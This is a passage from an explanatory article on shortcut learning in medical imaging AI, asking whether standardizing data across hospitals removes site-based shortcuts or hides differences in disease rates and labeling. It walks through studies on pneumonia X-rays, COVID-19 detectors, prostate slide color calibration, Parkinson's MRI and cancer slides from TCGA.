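# Does standardizing medical data reduce shortcut learning or hide distribution shift?

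## How a model learns the hospital instead of the disease

Medical imaging AI reads X-rays, MRI scans, tissue slides and similar images and estimates whether a patient has a disease. Most of these systems are deep neural networks, which learn from many thousands of images, each labeled with the right answer. During training, the network adjusts millions of internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Developers don't give it rules for spotting the disease or tell it which parts of an image matter, so it can use any pattern that correlates with the label, including patterns that come from the hospital and have nothing to do with the patient's illness.

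Networks that learn such patterns often fail at other hospitals. One proposed remedy is upstream data standardization, meaning any step that makes data from different sites alike before a model uses them. Researchers disagree about whether this solves the problem or only makes the differences between hospitals harder to detect.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease, and that stops predicting it elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) collects many examples. Some shortcuts are traces of what a clinician already suspected or did, such as the ink circle around a suspicious mole or the chest tube that treats a collapsed lung. Others come from the hospital itself. Its scanners and protocols give its images a recognizable style, and a specialist cancer hospital sees more diseased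 patients than a community hospital does. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists other names for the same behavior, including spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behavior, the last after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

Developers catch overfitting, in which a network memorizes random noise in its training images, by testing the network on images they held back from training. This test misses shortcut learning because images held back from the same hospitals contain the same shortcuts. Exposing a shortcut usually takes external validation, which means testing on data from a hospital that supplied none of the training data.

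The shortcut that matters most for standardization is the hospital. An image's site signature is the information that lets a classifier tell where the image was made. Researchers look for it with a site probe, a classifier trained to identify an image's site. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of brain MRI, "site" covers the scanner, the scan settings and the people each center recruited. The signature can therefore include information about patients, and a remedy that corrects only for scanners and scan settings may leave that information in place.

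### A rule with no medical knowledge

Suppose a developer pools 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A and 1,000 from hospital B. At A, 40% of the patients have pneumonia, compared with 4% at B. The pool then holds 440 patients with pneumonia, 400 of them from A, and 1,560 without it, 600 of them from A.

The rule "flag every image from A" catches 400 of the 440 ill patients (91%) and wrongly flags 600 of the 1,560 healthy ones (38%). The usual summary of this performance is the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The probability that the ill patient comes from A and the healthy one from B is 0.56, and the rule ranks these pairs correctly. The probability that both come from the same hospital is 0.41, and the rule gives these pairs equal scores. The AUC is therefore 0.56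 plus half of 0.41, or about 0.76. Many readers would take that for a mediocre but working pneumonia detector.

At a new hospital C the rule gives every patient the same score, and its AUC is 0.5.

This shortcut works only if the network can recognize the site and the disease is more common at one site than the other. If 22% of the patients at both A and B had pneumonia, the rule would score 0.5 on the pooled data too, however easily a network could tell the hospitals apart. A real network can also start from an estimate of 40% or 4%, depending on the site, and then adjust it based on how the lungs look. Such a network has learned something about pneumonia, but its score on the pooled data overstates how much.

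### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in real data in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. In the Mount Sinai set, 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH set and 1.0% in the Indiana set. The team trained networks on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and kept the Indiana images for external validation.

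The network trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two, and 0.815 in Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from sorting patients by hospital. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's average pneumonia rate, as in the A-and-B example, scored 0.861. When the researchers tested the joint network on one hospital at a time, so that knowing the site could no longer help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

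Networks trained at a single hospital also performed worse on some outside images. The NIH network fell from 0.750 on NIH images to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images, and the Mount Sinai network fell from 0.802 on Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images. Neither fell significantly in Indiana, so performance was significantly worse at outside hospitals in three of the five comparisons. The two Indiana results are weak evidence that the networks transfer well, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide.

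The team trained a network to test whether it could identify the hospital from an image. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). One clue was a small metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the site, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspected that subtle differences in scanning protocol, image processing or file compression also helped reveal the hospital.

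A network could also distinguish, without error, portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department. The researchers later found the reason by inspecting the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta devices and the emergency department used Fujifilm devices, whose images were archived with inverted colors and distinctive lettering. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. A model trained and deployed in a single hospital can therefore still learn a site shortcut.

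Real hospitals differ in many ways at once, so these comparisons alone cannot show that unequal pneumonia rates encourage a network to use the shortcut. Zech and colleagues tested this by drawing five groups of 20,000 patients, each half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and changing how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
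|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The hospitals and their equipment were the same in every row, so every network could use the site signature. The signature improved the score on familiar hospitals only when it carried information about pneumonia, and the networks with the best scores there did worst in Indiana. This experiment is the strongest evidence in the study because so little else varied. The source of the pneumonia cases did vary, however. At a rate of 0.1%, a hospital contributes only about ten cases, so in the extreme groups almost all of the network's examples of the disease came from one hospital. That narrower range of examples may explain some of the drop in performance in Indiana.

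### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, developers had few X-rays of COVID-19 patients and often took the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington studied models trained on such data in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, and called this arrangement "worst-case confounding". In the two-hospital example, this means a disease rate of 100% at A and 0% at B, so a rule that flags every image from A has an AUC of 1.0. Janizek pointed out that techniques for weakening a shortcut work when the association is loose but fail when it is perfect.

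According to the Allen School (2021), the university's computer science school, the team trained networks on a dataset assembled the way earlier papers had done it, then tested them on held-back images from that dataset and on a second dataset that stood in for new hospitals. The networks still performed well on the held-back images, but their accuracy fell by half on the second dataset. The second dataset's images came from a single region, and the researchers presumed it was less prone to confounding, but networks trained on it had a similar drop in accuracy on outside images.

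A fall in accuracy alone does not identify its cause, because two collections can differ in their patients and labels as well as their shortcuts. The team therefore mapped the pixels that most influenced the networks, which were sometimes in the lungs and sometimes in the left-right markers, the image corners or the diaphragm. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the researchers audited hundreds of networks. They also swapped the written text between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray and found that performance depended on the text. This is more direct evidence of a shortcut than the fall in accuracy, because the swap did not change the lungs. Changing the data had a large effect, while changing the network's design made little difference. The researchers advised that every participating hospital supply both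 positive and negative cases.

Later work on COVID-19 datasets supports the view that the way people assemble data matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one suspicious property, such as sharpness or contrast, and tests whether that property alone can separate positive from negative X-rays. It could in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists had compiled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The method only finds the properties it tests for, so the curated datasets could still contain other shortcuts.

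Most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report nor test for shortcut learning, according to *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues), a review of 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024.

### Acquisition, prevalence and annotation shift

A shortcut causes harm when the data change. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) classifies these shifts by cause. It uses X for the image, Y for the label and Z for the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and describes each kind of shift as a change in a different probability.

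Acquisition shift is a change in how hospitals produce images. The same body gives a different image, so P(X|Z) changes. For example, a research hospital might train a brain tumor model on scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine, then send the model to a clinic that uses conventional 1.5-tesla machines, whose weaker magnets give images of different quality.

Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), how common the disease is among the patients examined. In the pneumonia study, most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Even if both places had used the same machines and read the X-rays the same way, their pneumonia rates would have been very different.

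Annotation shift is a change in how cases are labeled, so P(Y|X) changes and two hospitals would label the same image differently. Software labeled Mount Sinai's cases from radiologists' reports, counting a case as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. The other two hospitals had stricter labels.

A hospital's disease rate can reflect several distribution shifts at once. Zech and colleagues attributed Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate to both sicker patients and looser labels, but they could not say how much each contributed. A model that learns to associate Mount Sinai with pneumonia therefore learns the combined effect of both.

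Castro and colleagues also named a population shift, in which patients differ in age, sex or genetics, and a manifestation shift, in which the disease looks different in the body. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of a large body of technical work, defines distribution shift more narrowly, as a change in the images while the relation between image and label stays fixed. That definition excludes annotation shift, so a method that succeeds under it may not help at all with differences in labeling.

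Each kind of shift needs a different repair. For acquisition shift, developers can align images, resample them to a common resolution and even out their brightness. For prevalence shift, developers who know the disease rate at the new hospital can weight each training case by the rate of its label there divided by the rate in the training data. For annotation shift, Castro and colleagues saw no clear solution other than agreeing on the labels again or redoing some of them. Methods that reduce the effect of acquisition shift will fail under prevalence shift, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024).

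A network that uses no shortcut can still give less reliable alarms at one hospital than at another. Suppose that at its operating point, the score threshold above which it flags a case, it flags 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones at both hospitals A and B. Of A's 1,000 patients, 400 are ill, so the network flags 360 ill and 120 healthy people, and 75% of its alarms are right. Of B's 1,000 patients, 40 are ill, so it flags 36 ill and 192 healthy people, and only 16% of its alarms are right. A doctor at B who trusted an alarm as much as a doctor at A would be wrong most of the time. Making the images from A and B identical in style would not change either percentage.

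### What each form of standardization changes

Upstream data standardization comes in three forms, which act at different points between the patient and the model.

An acquisition standard is a rule on how hospitals produce data. It may fix scanner settings, the staining of tissue slides, machine calibration or the minimum quality of equipment. An exchange standard is a rule on how hospitals package, label and send data. The main examples are DICOM, a format for medical images, and FHIR, a format for health records. An exchange standard leaves the image itself largely unchanged. Harmonization is processing that changes images or measurements already collected so that data from different sites look alike, for example by adjusting each site's measurements to a common average and spread.

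Three kinds of standardization would affect the X-rays from Mount Sinai's two departments differently. An exchange standard could require every file to record its color scheme, so that receiving software could flip the inverted emergency-department images. The network would lose that clue, but the lettering and each manufacturer's finer traces would remain. An acquisition standard could require the same settings and markers on every device, which would remove more of the differences between devices in new X-rays but would not change those already in the archive. Harmonization software could try to erase the remaining traces from archived images, though it might also alter medically useful detail. None of the three would change the pneumonia rates, which were 41.1% among ward patients and 32.8% among emergency patients.

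The timing of standardization also matters. Lin and colleagues argued that adapting a finished model to a new hospital's data may not help if the model relies on a shortcut, because adaptation depends on the model having sound knowledge to carry over. By the same reasoning, standardizing the training data could stop a network from learning the shortcut, but standardizing only the images given to a finished network would not teach it to recognize the disease.

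### Two questions about one remedy

Whether standardization reduces shortcut learning and whether it hides distribution shift are separate questions. The first is whether the model stops using the site to make its predictions. The second is whether developers, doctors and regulators can still see that the sites differ in their patients and labels as well as in their machines.

If software processes the images from A and B so thoroughly that no site probe can separate them, a network trained on them can no longer flag everything from A and has to look for pneumonia. But someone who sees only the processed images has also lost a sign that A and B treat different patients, and the alarms at B are still wrong five times out of six. If the processing is weaker, the images may look alike to a radiologist while a probe can still tell them apart. The shortcut then survives, and the people who might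 have noticed it have less evidence of it. An exchange standard can produce the opposite case, in which every file records its hospital and scanner, so anyone can compare the sites, but the signature stays in the pixels for a network to use.

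## The view that standardization removes shortcuts at the source

A network cannot exploit a difference that is no longer in the data. Supporters of upstream standardization build their case on this point. The full argument has five premises:

1. A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if its images carry a site signature.
2. Much of that signature comes from scanners, settings and processing software, and not from the patients.
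3. Hospitals or software can remove these technical differences and leave the signs of disease intact.
4. A network trained on the cleaned images has to predict the label from what remains, and the signs of disease are the most useful thing left.
5. Because the cleaning happens before any model sees the images, one repair serves every model that anyone later trains on them.

That a site shortcut needs a site signature is true almost by definition. The argument depends far more on the claim that someone can take out the technical differences without touching the disease. Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour (2025), in *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, call this the central hypothesis of their field and express it as a formula:

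x = f(b, s) + ε

Here x is the scan of one patient at one site, b is everything biological about the patient, such as age and disease, s is everything about the site's equipment and procedures, and ε is random noise. Standardization tries to hold s constant, or remove its effect, while b varies freely. Yang and colleagues concluded from their survey that current techniques can make scans from different sites alike, but that researchers must still check that the biological information survives.

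Standardizing the data once appeals to people who expect to train many models. Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* that one corrected image can support several tasks, such as measuring brain regions and filling in missing scans.

Supporters also have practical objections to repairing the models instead. Ji, Salmon and colleagues (2025) argue in *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* that developers cannot realistically adjust and revalidate a model at every new hospital, and that doing so causes problems under medical device rules. An adjusted model can still fail later, when a scanner part wears out or the manufacturer updates the scanner's software. Training on randomly altered colors can make a model more tolerant, but developers cannot anticipate every future scanner.

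### How the methods work

An acquisition standard is meant to prevent differences between hospitals' data from arising. In MRI, giving every hospital the same settings is not enough, because each manufacturer implements the pulse sequence, a timed program of radio pulses and magnetic field changes, in ways that users mostly cannot see or adjust. Pulseq, an open-source tool, lets researchers write one sequence and run it on scanners from different manufacturers. Yang and colleagues describe a test on two such scanners in which measurements of a phantom, an artificial test object, agreed 2.5 times better with Pulseq than with the manufacturers' own sequences. In human brains, Pulseq cut the variation between scanners in one measure of water diffusion by 35% to 50%. Nobody has yet tried such tools widely enough to show how much of the difference between hospitals they would remove.

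Physical calibration corrects a device by having it measure an object whose true values are known. Ji and colleagues applied it to scanners that digitize slides of stained tissue. Their reference object is a glass slide with patches of a biological polymer, stained at different strengths to resemble tissue. The manufacturer measures the color of each patch with a spectrophotometer. A hospital then scans the slide with the same settings it uses for patients. Comparing the scanned colors with the measured ones gives a profile of how that scanner distorts color, and software uses the profile to convert each patient's image to standard colors. No patient data go into the profile, so a hospital's mix of ill and healthy people cannot affect it.

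Intensity matching uses only the images. The simplest version, z-score normalization, subtracts an image's average brightness from every pixel and divides by the standard deviation. Histogram matching gives the image the same whole brightness distribution as a reference image. If the brightest 10% of pixels start at 150 in the new image and at 200 in the reference, the software changes 150 to 200, and it does the same at every other percentage. The Macenko method similarly estimates how the two standard stains look in each tissue slide and shifts them to match a reference.

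X-rays need more than a linear adjustment, according to Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction*. CT scanners calibrate their images to a common scale, called Hounsfield units, but X-ray machines have no universal equivalent, and their sensors respond to exposure along different curves. The team therefore trained a small network to choose a correction curve for each image. With brightness I scaled to run from 0 to 1, the software repeatedly applies

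I_new = I + α · I · (1 − I)

where the network picks a value of α between −1 and 1 for each round. If α is 0.4, a mid-gray pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.6, a bright pixel of 0.9 becomes about 0.94, and pure black and pure white stay as they are. Every pixel follows the same curve, so the correction cannot paint in or erase a local detail.

Image translation gives the software much more freedom, letting it redraw an image in the style of a target site. In a cycle-GAN, a widely used version, one network converts images from A's style to B's, and another converts them from B's to A's. Further networks are trained to distinguish converted images from real ones, and the converters train until their output is hard to tell from real images. The same patient has rarely had the same scan at both hospitals, so the software usually has no correct answer to copy. Instead, the method requires that an image converted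 to B's style and back match the original.

HACA3, a method for brain MRI, separates each scan into its anatomy, its contrast and its level of artifacts, meaning flaws such as noise. It then generates a new image by combining the anatomy of the patient's scan with the contrast of a scan from the target site. Image translation networks can invent or alter tissue, which Ji and colleagues call hallucination. Statistical methods such as ComBat adjust only the measurements taken from images and leave the images unchanged.

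Adversarial removal acts on what a model learns. Souza, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *HarmonyTM*, used it in a model that recognizes Parkinson's disease in brain MRI. The model has an encoder, which turns a scan into 768 numbers, and a classifier that predicts the disease from those numbers. The researchers added a second classifier that tries to name the scanner. After some initial training, each small batch of scans goes through three steps:

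1. The encoder and the disease classifier train to recognize Parkinson's.
2. The encoder stays fixed while the scanner classifier trains to name the scanner from the encoder's numbers.
3. The encoder trains again, this time to push the scanner classifier's answers toward random guessing.

Over many rounds of adversarial removal, the encoder should stop passing on information about the scanner. The images do not change, so a developer who trains a different model has to repeat the process.

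### Color calibration at outside hospitals

The color calibration study provides the best evidence for this view from external hospitals. Ji and colleagues trained a network to detect and grade prostate cancer on 3,651 biopsy slides from a Swedish screening trial, all digitized on one scanner model. They tested it on 1,161 slides from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark and Stavanger University Hospital in Norway. Each hospital used a different scanner, and none used the scanner model from the training set. For each correction method, the team corrected both the training and test slides and retrained the network.

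The table shows the network's agreement with the pathologists' grades, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between pathologists is typically between 0.5 and 0.8.

| Hospital | Test slides | No correction | Physical calibration | Macenko | Cycle-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska | 229 | 0.354 | 0.738 | 0.650 | 0.655 |
| Aarhus | 72 | 0.423 | 0.452 | 0.408 | 0.368 |
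| Stavanger | 860 | 0.439 | 0.619 | 0.281 | 0.623 |

Physical calibration was the only method that did not lower agreement at any hospital, although its gain at Aarhus was too small to distinguish from chance. The cycle-GAN matched it at Stavanger, where the team trained it on 368 local slides, but made grading worse at Aarhus, where the team had only 30. A small clinic could scan a reference slide, but it might not have enough images to train a translation network.

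The team used 100 other slides from Karolinska to choose the model's settings and operating point, then applied them unchanged at all three hospitals. Aarhus and Stavanger are therefore stricter tests of physical calibration, and Stavanger, the larger of the two, showed a clear gain.

Calibration helped because the new scanner had shifted the network's scores, so the operating point no longer fitted. The network could already separate cancer from healthy tissue without it. At Stavanger the AUC for detecting cancer was 0.982 without calibration and 0.976 with it, and it changed little at the other two hospitals. Despite that high AUC, the uncalibrated network caught only 51.8% of the cancers at Stavanger, or about 130 of 251. With calibration it caught 90.4%, or about 227, while false alarms rose from about 2 to 25 among 609 healthy slides.

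This is strong evidence that standardization can repair acquisition shift, but it is not evidence about shortcuts. All the training slides came from one trial and one scanner model, so the network had no differences between hospitals to exploit during training.

A second model gained less from calibration. It was built on UNI, a large network already trained on a broad collection of tissue images. Calibration raised the model's agreement with pathologists from 0.547 to 0.670 at Stavanger, but the gains at Karolinska (0.739 to 0.760) and Aarhus (0.424 to 0.459) were not statistically significant.

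The reference slide corrects for the scanner's effect on color but not for differences in how laboratories prepare and stain tissue. The standard also has to be accurate. The model did worse with the color profile that the training scanner's manufacturer builds into its images than with no correction. Richard Salmon, one of the researchers, is the founder and chief executive of PathQA, which makes the slide, so an independent replication would be valuable.

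### The largest gain and the usual gain

A smaller test of the same kind, in the SPIE Digital Library, compared harmonization techniques on 1,796 brain MRI scans from twelve studies, used to train models to recognize Parkinson's disease. Histogram matching alone did not improve on the 78% accuracy of the model trained on unharmonized scans. When histogram matching was combined with a method that aligns the average brightness of each tissue type, the resulting model reached 74% accuracy on an independent test set, compared with 67% for the unharmonized model.

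In *All you need is data preparation*, Seoni, Shahini and colleagues (2024) reviewed harmonization studies published between 2013 and 2023 that used images from several centers or devices. They reported that harmonization improved AI performance in every type of imaging they covered. Color normalization raised AUC by up to 0.25 on external test sets, and grayscale normalization raised classification accuracy by up to 24.42%.

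Figures like these give the best result that any of the studies obtained and leave out how often harmonization gave a small gain, no gain or a loss. In the prostate study, for example, the Macenko method raised kappa by 0.30 at Karolinska compared with no correction, but lowered it by 0.02 at Aarhus and by 0.16 at Stavanger. A reviewer could truthfully write that the method improved grading "by up to 0.30", although the average gain across the three hospitals was only 0.04 and two of them had better results without it.

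AUC cannot exceed 1.0, so a gain of 0.25 is possible only if the uncorrected model scored 0.75 or less. The largest gains therefore come from models that performed badly at the outside hospital, and hospitals where a model already works fairly well should expect smaller ones. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a harmonization method that worked than one that didn't, which would make even the average gain across published studies too high.

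### Acquisition and missed disease in chest X-rays

The case for standardization also rests on evidence that differences in how images are acquired can harm particular groups of patients. Networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which clinicians cannot do, and some networks perform worse for underserved patients. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Lotter found that the way hospitals acquire images affects how well a network can recognize race, and that reducing the influence of these acquisition factors lowers underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to miss disease more often in some groups than in others.

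*RadDiff* (2026), which introduces a tool for describing in words how two sets of medical images differ, describes a mechanism in which acquisition factors make the images of some racial groups look less abnormal, and the network learns to overlook disease in them. It lists standardizing acquisition, rebalancing the training data and designing models with fairness in mind as possible remedies.

Lotter's result links a harmful bias to the way hospitals make images, as supporters of standardization would predict. It is weaker evidence that standardization would reduce that bias, because reducing the influence of acquisition factors on a model's predictions is different from requiring hospitals to acquire images in the same way. It would take a separate study to show that such a requirement has the same effect.

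Later work suggests looking for the bias in false alarm rates as well as AUC. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reports tests of 299 chest X-ray models on images from two hospital collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. None of the models had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either hospital. At a shared operating point, however, the false alarm rate differed significantly by race in 259 of the models on MIMIC-CXR and 140 on CheXpert. As with the prostate slides, the models ranked patients about equally well in every group, but the same score did not mean the same thing across groups.

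These gaps appeared within single hospitals, so differences between hospitals cannot fully explain them, and making images from different hospitals look alike might not close them. If the gaps come from the different machines and procedures inside each hospital, an acquisition standard that also covered those might do more.

### Tests on familiar hospitals and scanners

The Parkinson's study comes closest to testing whether harmonization removes a shortcut, because its training data contained one. Souza and colleagues used 1,817 brain scans from 83 centers and 23 types of scanner. Many centers, including all those from a large Alzheimer's study, contributed scans only of healthy people, while others contributed scans only of people with Parkinson's. A network that recognized a scan's center could therefore often guess the diagnosis. Scanner type was less closely linked to disease, since several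 types were used at both kinds of center.

To avoid sharing patient data, the researchers used a traveling model, a single network that is sent from center to center and trained on each one's scans in turn. They simulated this process on one computer. Adversarial removal raised the accuracy of the network's Parkinson's predictions from 72% to 76% and its AUC from 0.78 to 0.82. The share of people with Parkinson's it classified correctly rose from 67% to 83%, but the share of healthy people it classified correctly fell from 75% to 69%.

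Scanner identification accuracy fell from 53% to 30%. Random guessing among 23 types would be right about 4% of the time, but a classifier can score around 30% without any information about the scanner by naming common types. This classifier had mostly begun to answer with two common types, which made up 37.5% of the test scans.

The improvement in diagnosis was less consistent. When the researchers trained the same network with all the scans in one place, removing the scanner information barely changed its accuracy, which went from 75% to 74%. AUC rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.81.

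None of these results comes from outside the database's 83 centers, so how either network would perform at a new hospital is unknown. *A multi-center distributed learning approach for Parkinson's disease classification*, which introduced the database, describes splitting each center's scans, where possible, into 80% for training and 20% for testing, which left 407 test scans. If the harmonization study kept that split, its gain of four percentage points amounts to about 16 scans. Because the test scans came from the same centers as the training scans, a network that relied on scanner differences would still have benefited from that shortcut in the test. The harmonized network largely lost this advantage and still did slightly better, which suggests that it had learned more about the disease.

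Lu and colleagues also tested their exposure correction on familiar scanners. They trained a network to classify breast density on mammograms from one scanner, then applied it to mammograms from two others, with and without the correction. On the first, a Senograph, the AUC was 0.52 when the software used the full brightness range, barely better than guessing. Limiting the images to the display range that radiologists use raised it to 0.80, and the learned correction raised it to 0.89. On the second, a Clearview, the AUC was 0.90 with or without the correction.

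In a separate test on pneumonia, the correction reduced the model's false alarms but made it miss more cases. Among 100 ill and 100 healthy patients X-rayed on an unfamiliar machine, the uncorrected model caught 97 of the ill but also flagged about 78 of the healthy. After correction, it caught about 73 of the ill and flagged about 30 of the healthy, close to its results on the machine that supplied its training images. A hospital using the model to avoid missing pneumonia might have preferred the uncorrected version.

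The learned correction also needed labeled images from each new scanner. It was trained by checking whether the existing classifier gave the right answers on the corrected images, so it depends on that classifier as well as on the scanner. For mammography, the training images covered only the two middle categories of breast density. On the Clearview, the correction improved results for these categories but worsened them for the least dense and most dense breasts. A correction that changes only brightness can therefore still favor the kinds of patients in its training data.

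### Scans that look more alike

The largest MRI study instead measured how consistent the images became. Hays and colleagues trained HACA3+, an extended version of HACA3, on scans of 996 people from 64 sites and 132 scanners. They then tested it on traveling subjects, people scanned on several machines. Because each person's brain is the same in every scan, most of the variation between that person's scans must come from the equipment.

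In one dataset, a healthy man had been scanned on 116 scanners. The researchers used software to measure the volumes of his brain regions, then calculated how much each volume varied between scanners as a percentage of its average. Harmonization with HACA3+ cut this variation from 6.2% to 1.5% for the white matter of the cerebrum and from 3.9% to 1.7% for the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. In eight of nine regions, the software's outlines also agreed better with those from his first scan after harmonization. Five volunteers scanned at three institutions showed a similar pattern, though the group was too small for statistical significance.

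HACA3+ did no better than the original HACA3 in either of these datasets, although it was trained on data from about six times as many scanners. It did match the target scans more closely in another dataset of 20 people, whose scans neither version was trained on. However, this comparison measured only the appearance of the images.

These results show that software can make scans of the same person more alike, but not that it removes shortcuts. Hays and colleagues did not train a disease classifier on the harmonized scans or test one at a new hospital, and a site probe might still identify the scanner even though brain volumes became steadier. They also had no correct brain outlines to compare with, so they could show that the measurements had become more consistent but not more accurate. Their training scans came mostly from healthy people and people with multiple sclerosis, and they have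 not tested the method on other patients. A developer who used it to prepare scans for a dementia classifier would need to check whether it preserves the changes that dementia causes.

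## The view that standardization hides the shift

Critics of upstream standardization argue that the site signature survives in features people cannot see, so networks keep using it. They also argue that once images look alike, developers and hospitals stop looking for the differences that remain, such as those in labeling and case mix (which patients a hospital sees and how ill they are).

Either claim could be true without the other. A network might use no information about the hospital while its developers overlook a tenfold difference in disease rates. Or developers might check disease rates and labels carefully and still release a network that identifies hospitals by image texture.

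### How a signature could survive

The claim about models holds only if four things are true. Standardization must correct only the differences its designers targeted, such as average color, and leave others, such as fine texture. A network must be able to detect the remaining differences. Those differences must correlate with the diagnosis in the training data, as they will if the hospitals have different disease rates. And the network must rely on them to make a diagnosis.

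A site probe can test the first two points. If it did no better than guessing on standardized images of new patients, the network would probably have no signature left to use. If it did better, the claim could still be false, because a diagnostic model might not use the signature. Testing whether it does requires an experiment like the pneumonia one, in which researchers changed how the cases were split between two hospitals. If standardization worked, a model's accuracy on new patients would barely change as the split became more uneven.

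Digital pathology is a useful test case because laboratories stain and scan tissue in visibly different ways, and researchers have long used color normalization to correct for the differences.

### Cancer slides from many sites

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify the site that had submitted each tumor slide. The slides came from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumor samples submitted by many hospitals and tissue banks. The average AUC for telling one site from all the others ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer.

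Patients' recorded characteristics explained little of the site signature. A network given only clinical facts, such as age and cancer stage, identified the site with an average AUC of 0.623. Most of the signature therefore probably came from how the sites prepared and digitized tissue, although a slide can also show biological differences that those facts omit.

The researchers repeated the test with two stain normalization methods, two grayscale conversions, and color augmentation, which changes colors at random during training so that a network cannot rely on them. Normalization made the sites harder to identify, but the average AUC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every normalization method. Normalization evened out some simple properties, such as average redness, but had little effect on texture, or how the brightness of neighboring pixels varies together. Forcing the texture to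 match as well could be harmful, because texture is closely tied to tumor biology.

Normalization did not fully remove even a pure color difference. The team took 69 slides from a single hospital and raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 of them by up to 5%. A network identified the altered slides with an AUC of 1.00 before normalization and at least 0.934 after it.

### Inflated accuracy and site-preserving splits

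Howard and colleagues then asked how much the signature had inflated estimates of accuracy. Researchers often estimate accuracy by cross-validation. They divide the patients into, say, three groups, train on two, test on the third, and rotate. If each site's patients are spread across all three groups, the network is tested on sites it has already seen. Preserved-site cross-validation puts all of a site's patients in the same group, so the network is never tested on a site it trained on.

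The team compared the two methods on 58 features, including mutations, survival and ancestry. Keeping sites apart lowered AUC by an average of 0.069. Of the 56 features that networks could predict under the ordinary method, 51 had a lower AUC and 20 were no longer detectable. Some of the largest losses were in features with no obvious visible sign in the tissue.

| Feature predicted from the slide | AUC with sites mixed | AUC with sites kept apart |
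|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, squamous lung cancer | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| RNF43 mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |

Most features that pathologists can recognize under a microscope, such as tumor grade, changed little. This is what one would expect if networks use the site mainly when the tissue itself contains little useful information.

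Color correction helped somewhat. The share of predictable features that became undetectable when sites were kept apart fell from 36% to 18% with Macenko normalization and to 27% with Reinhard. But under every correction method, more than 80% of predictable features still had a lower AUC when sites were kept apart.

A lower AUC at new sites does not prove that a network used a shortcut, because performance can drop there for other reasons. The team therefore looked at the University of Chicago, the only site where most breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained on other slides from Chicago were more likely to mislabel its patients of European ancestry as having African ancestry. This is direct evidence of a shortcut, though the sample included only three patients of European ancestry.

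Keeping sites apart makes it harder to balance the groups, since one site may supply most of the patients with a given mutation. Howard and colleagues had software choose the assignment of sites that minimized this error:

Error = Σ_f Σ_c (Σ_s m_sc · n_sf − N_f / k)²

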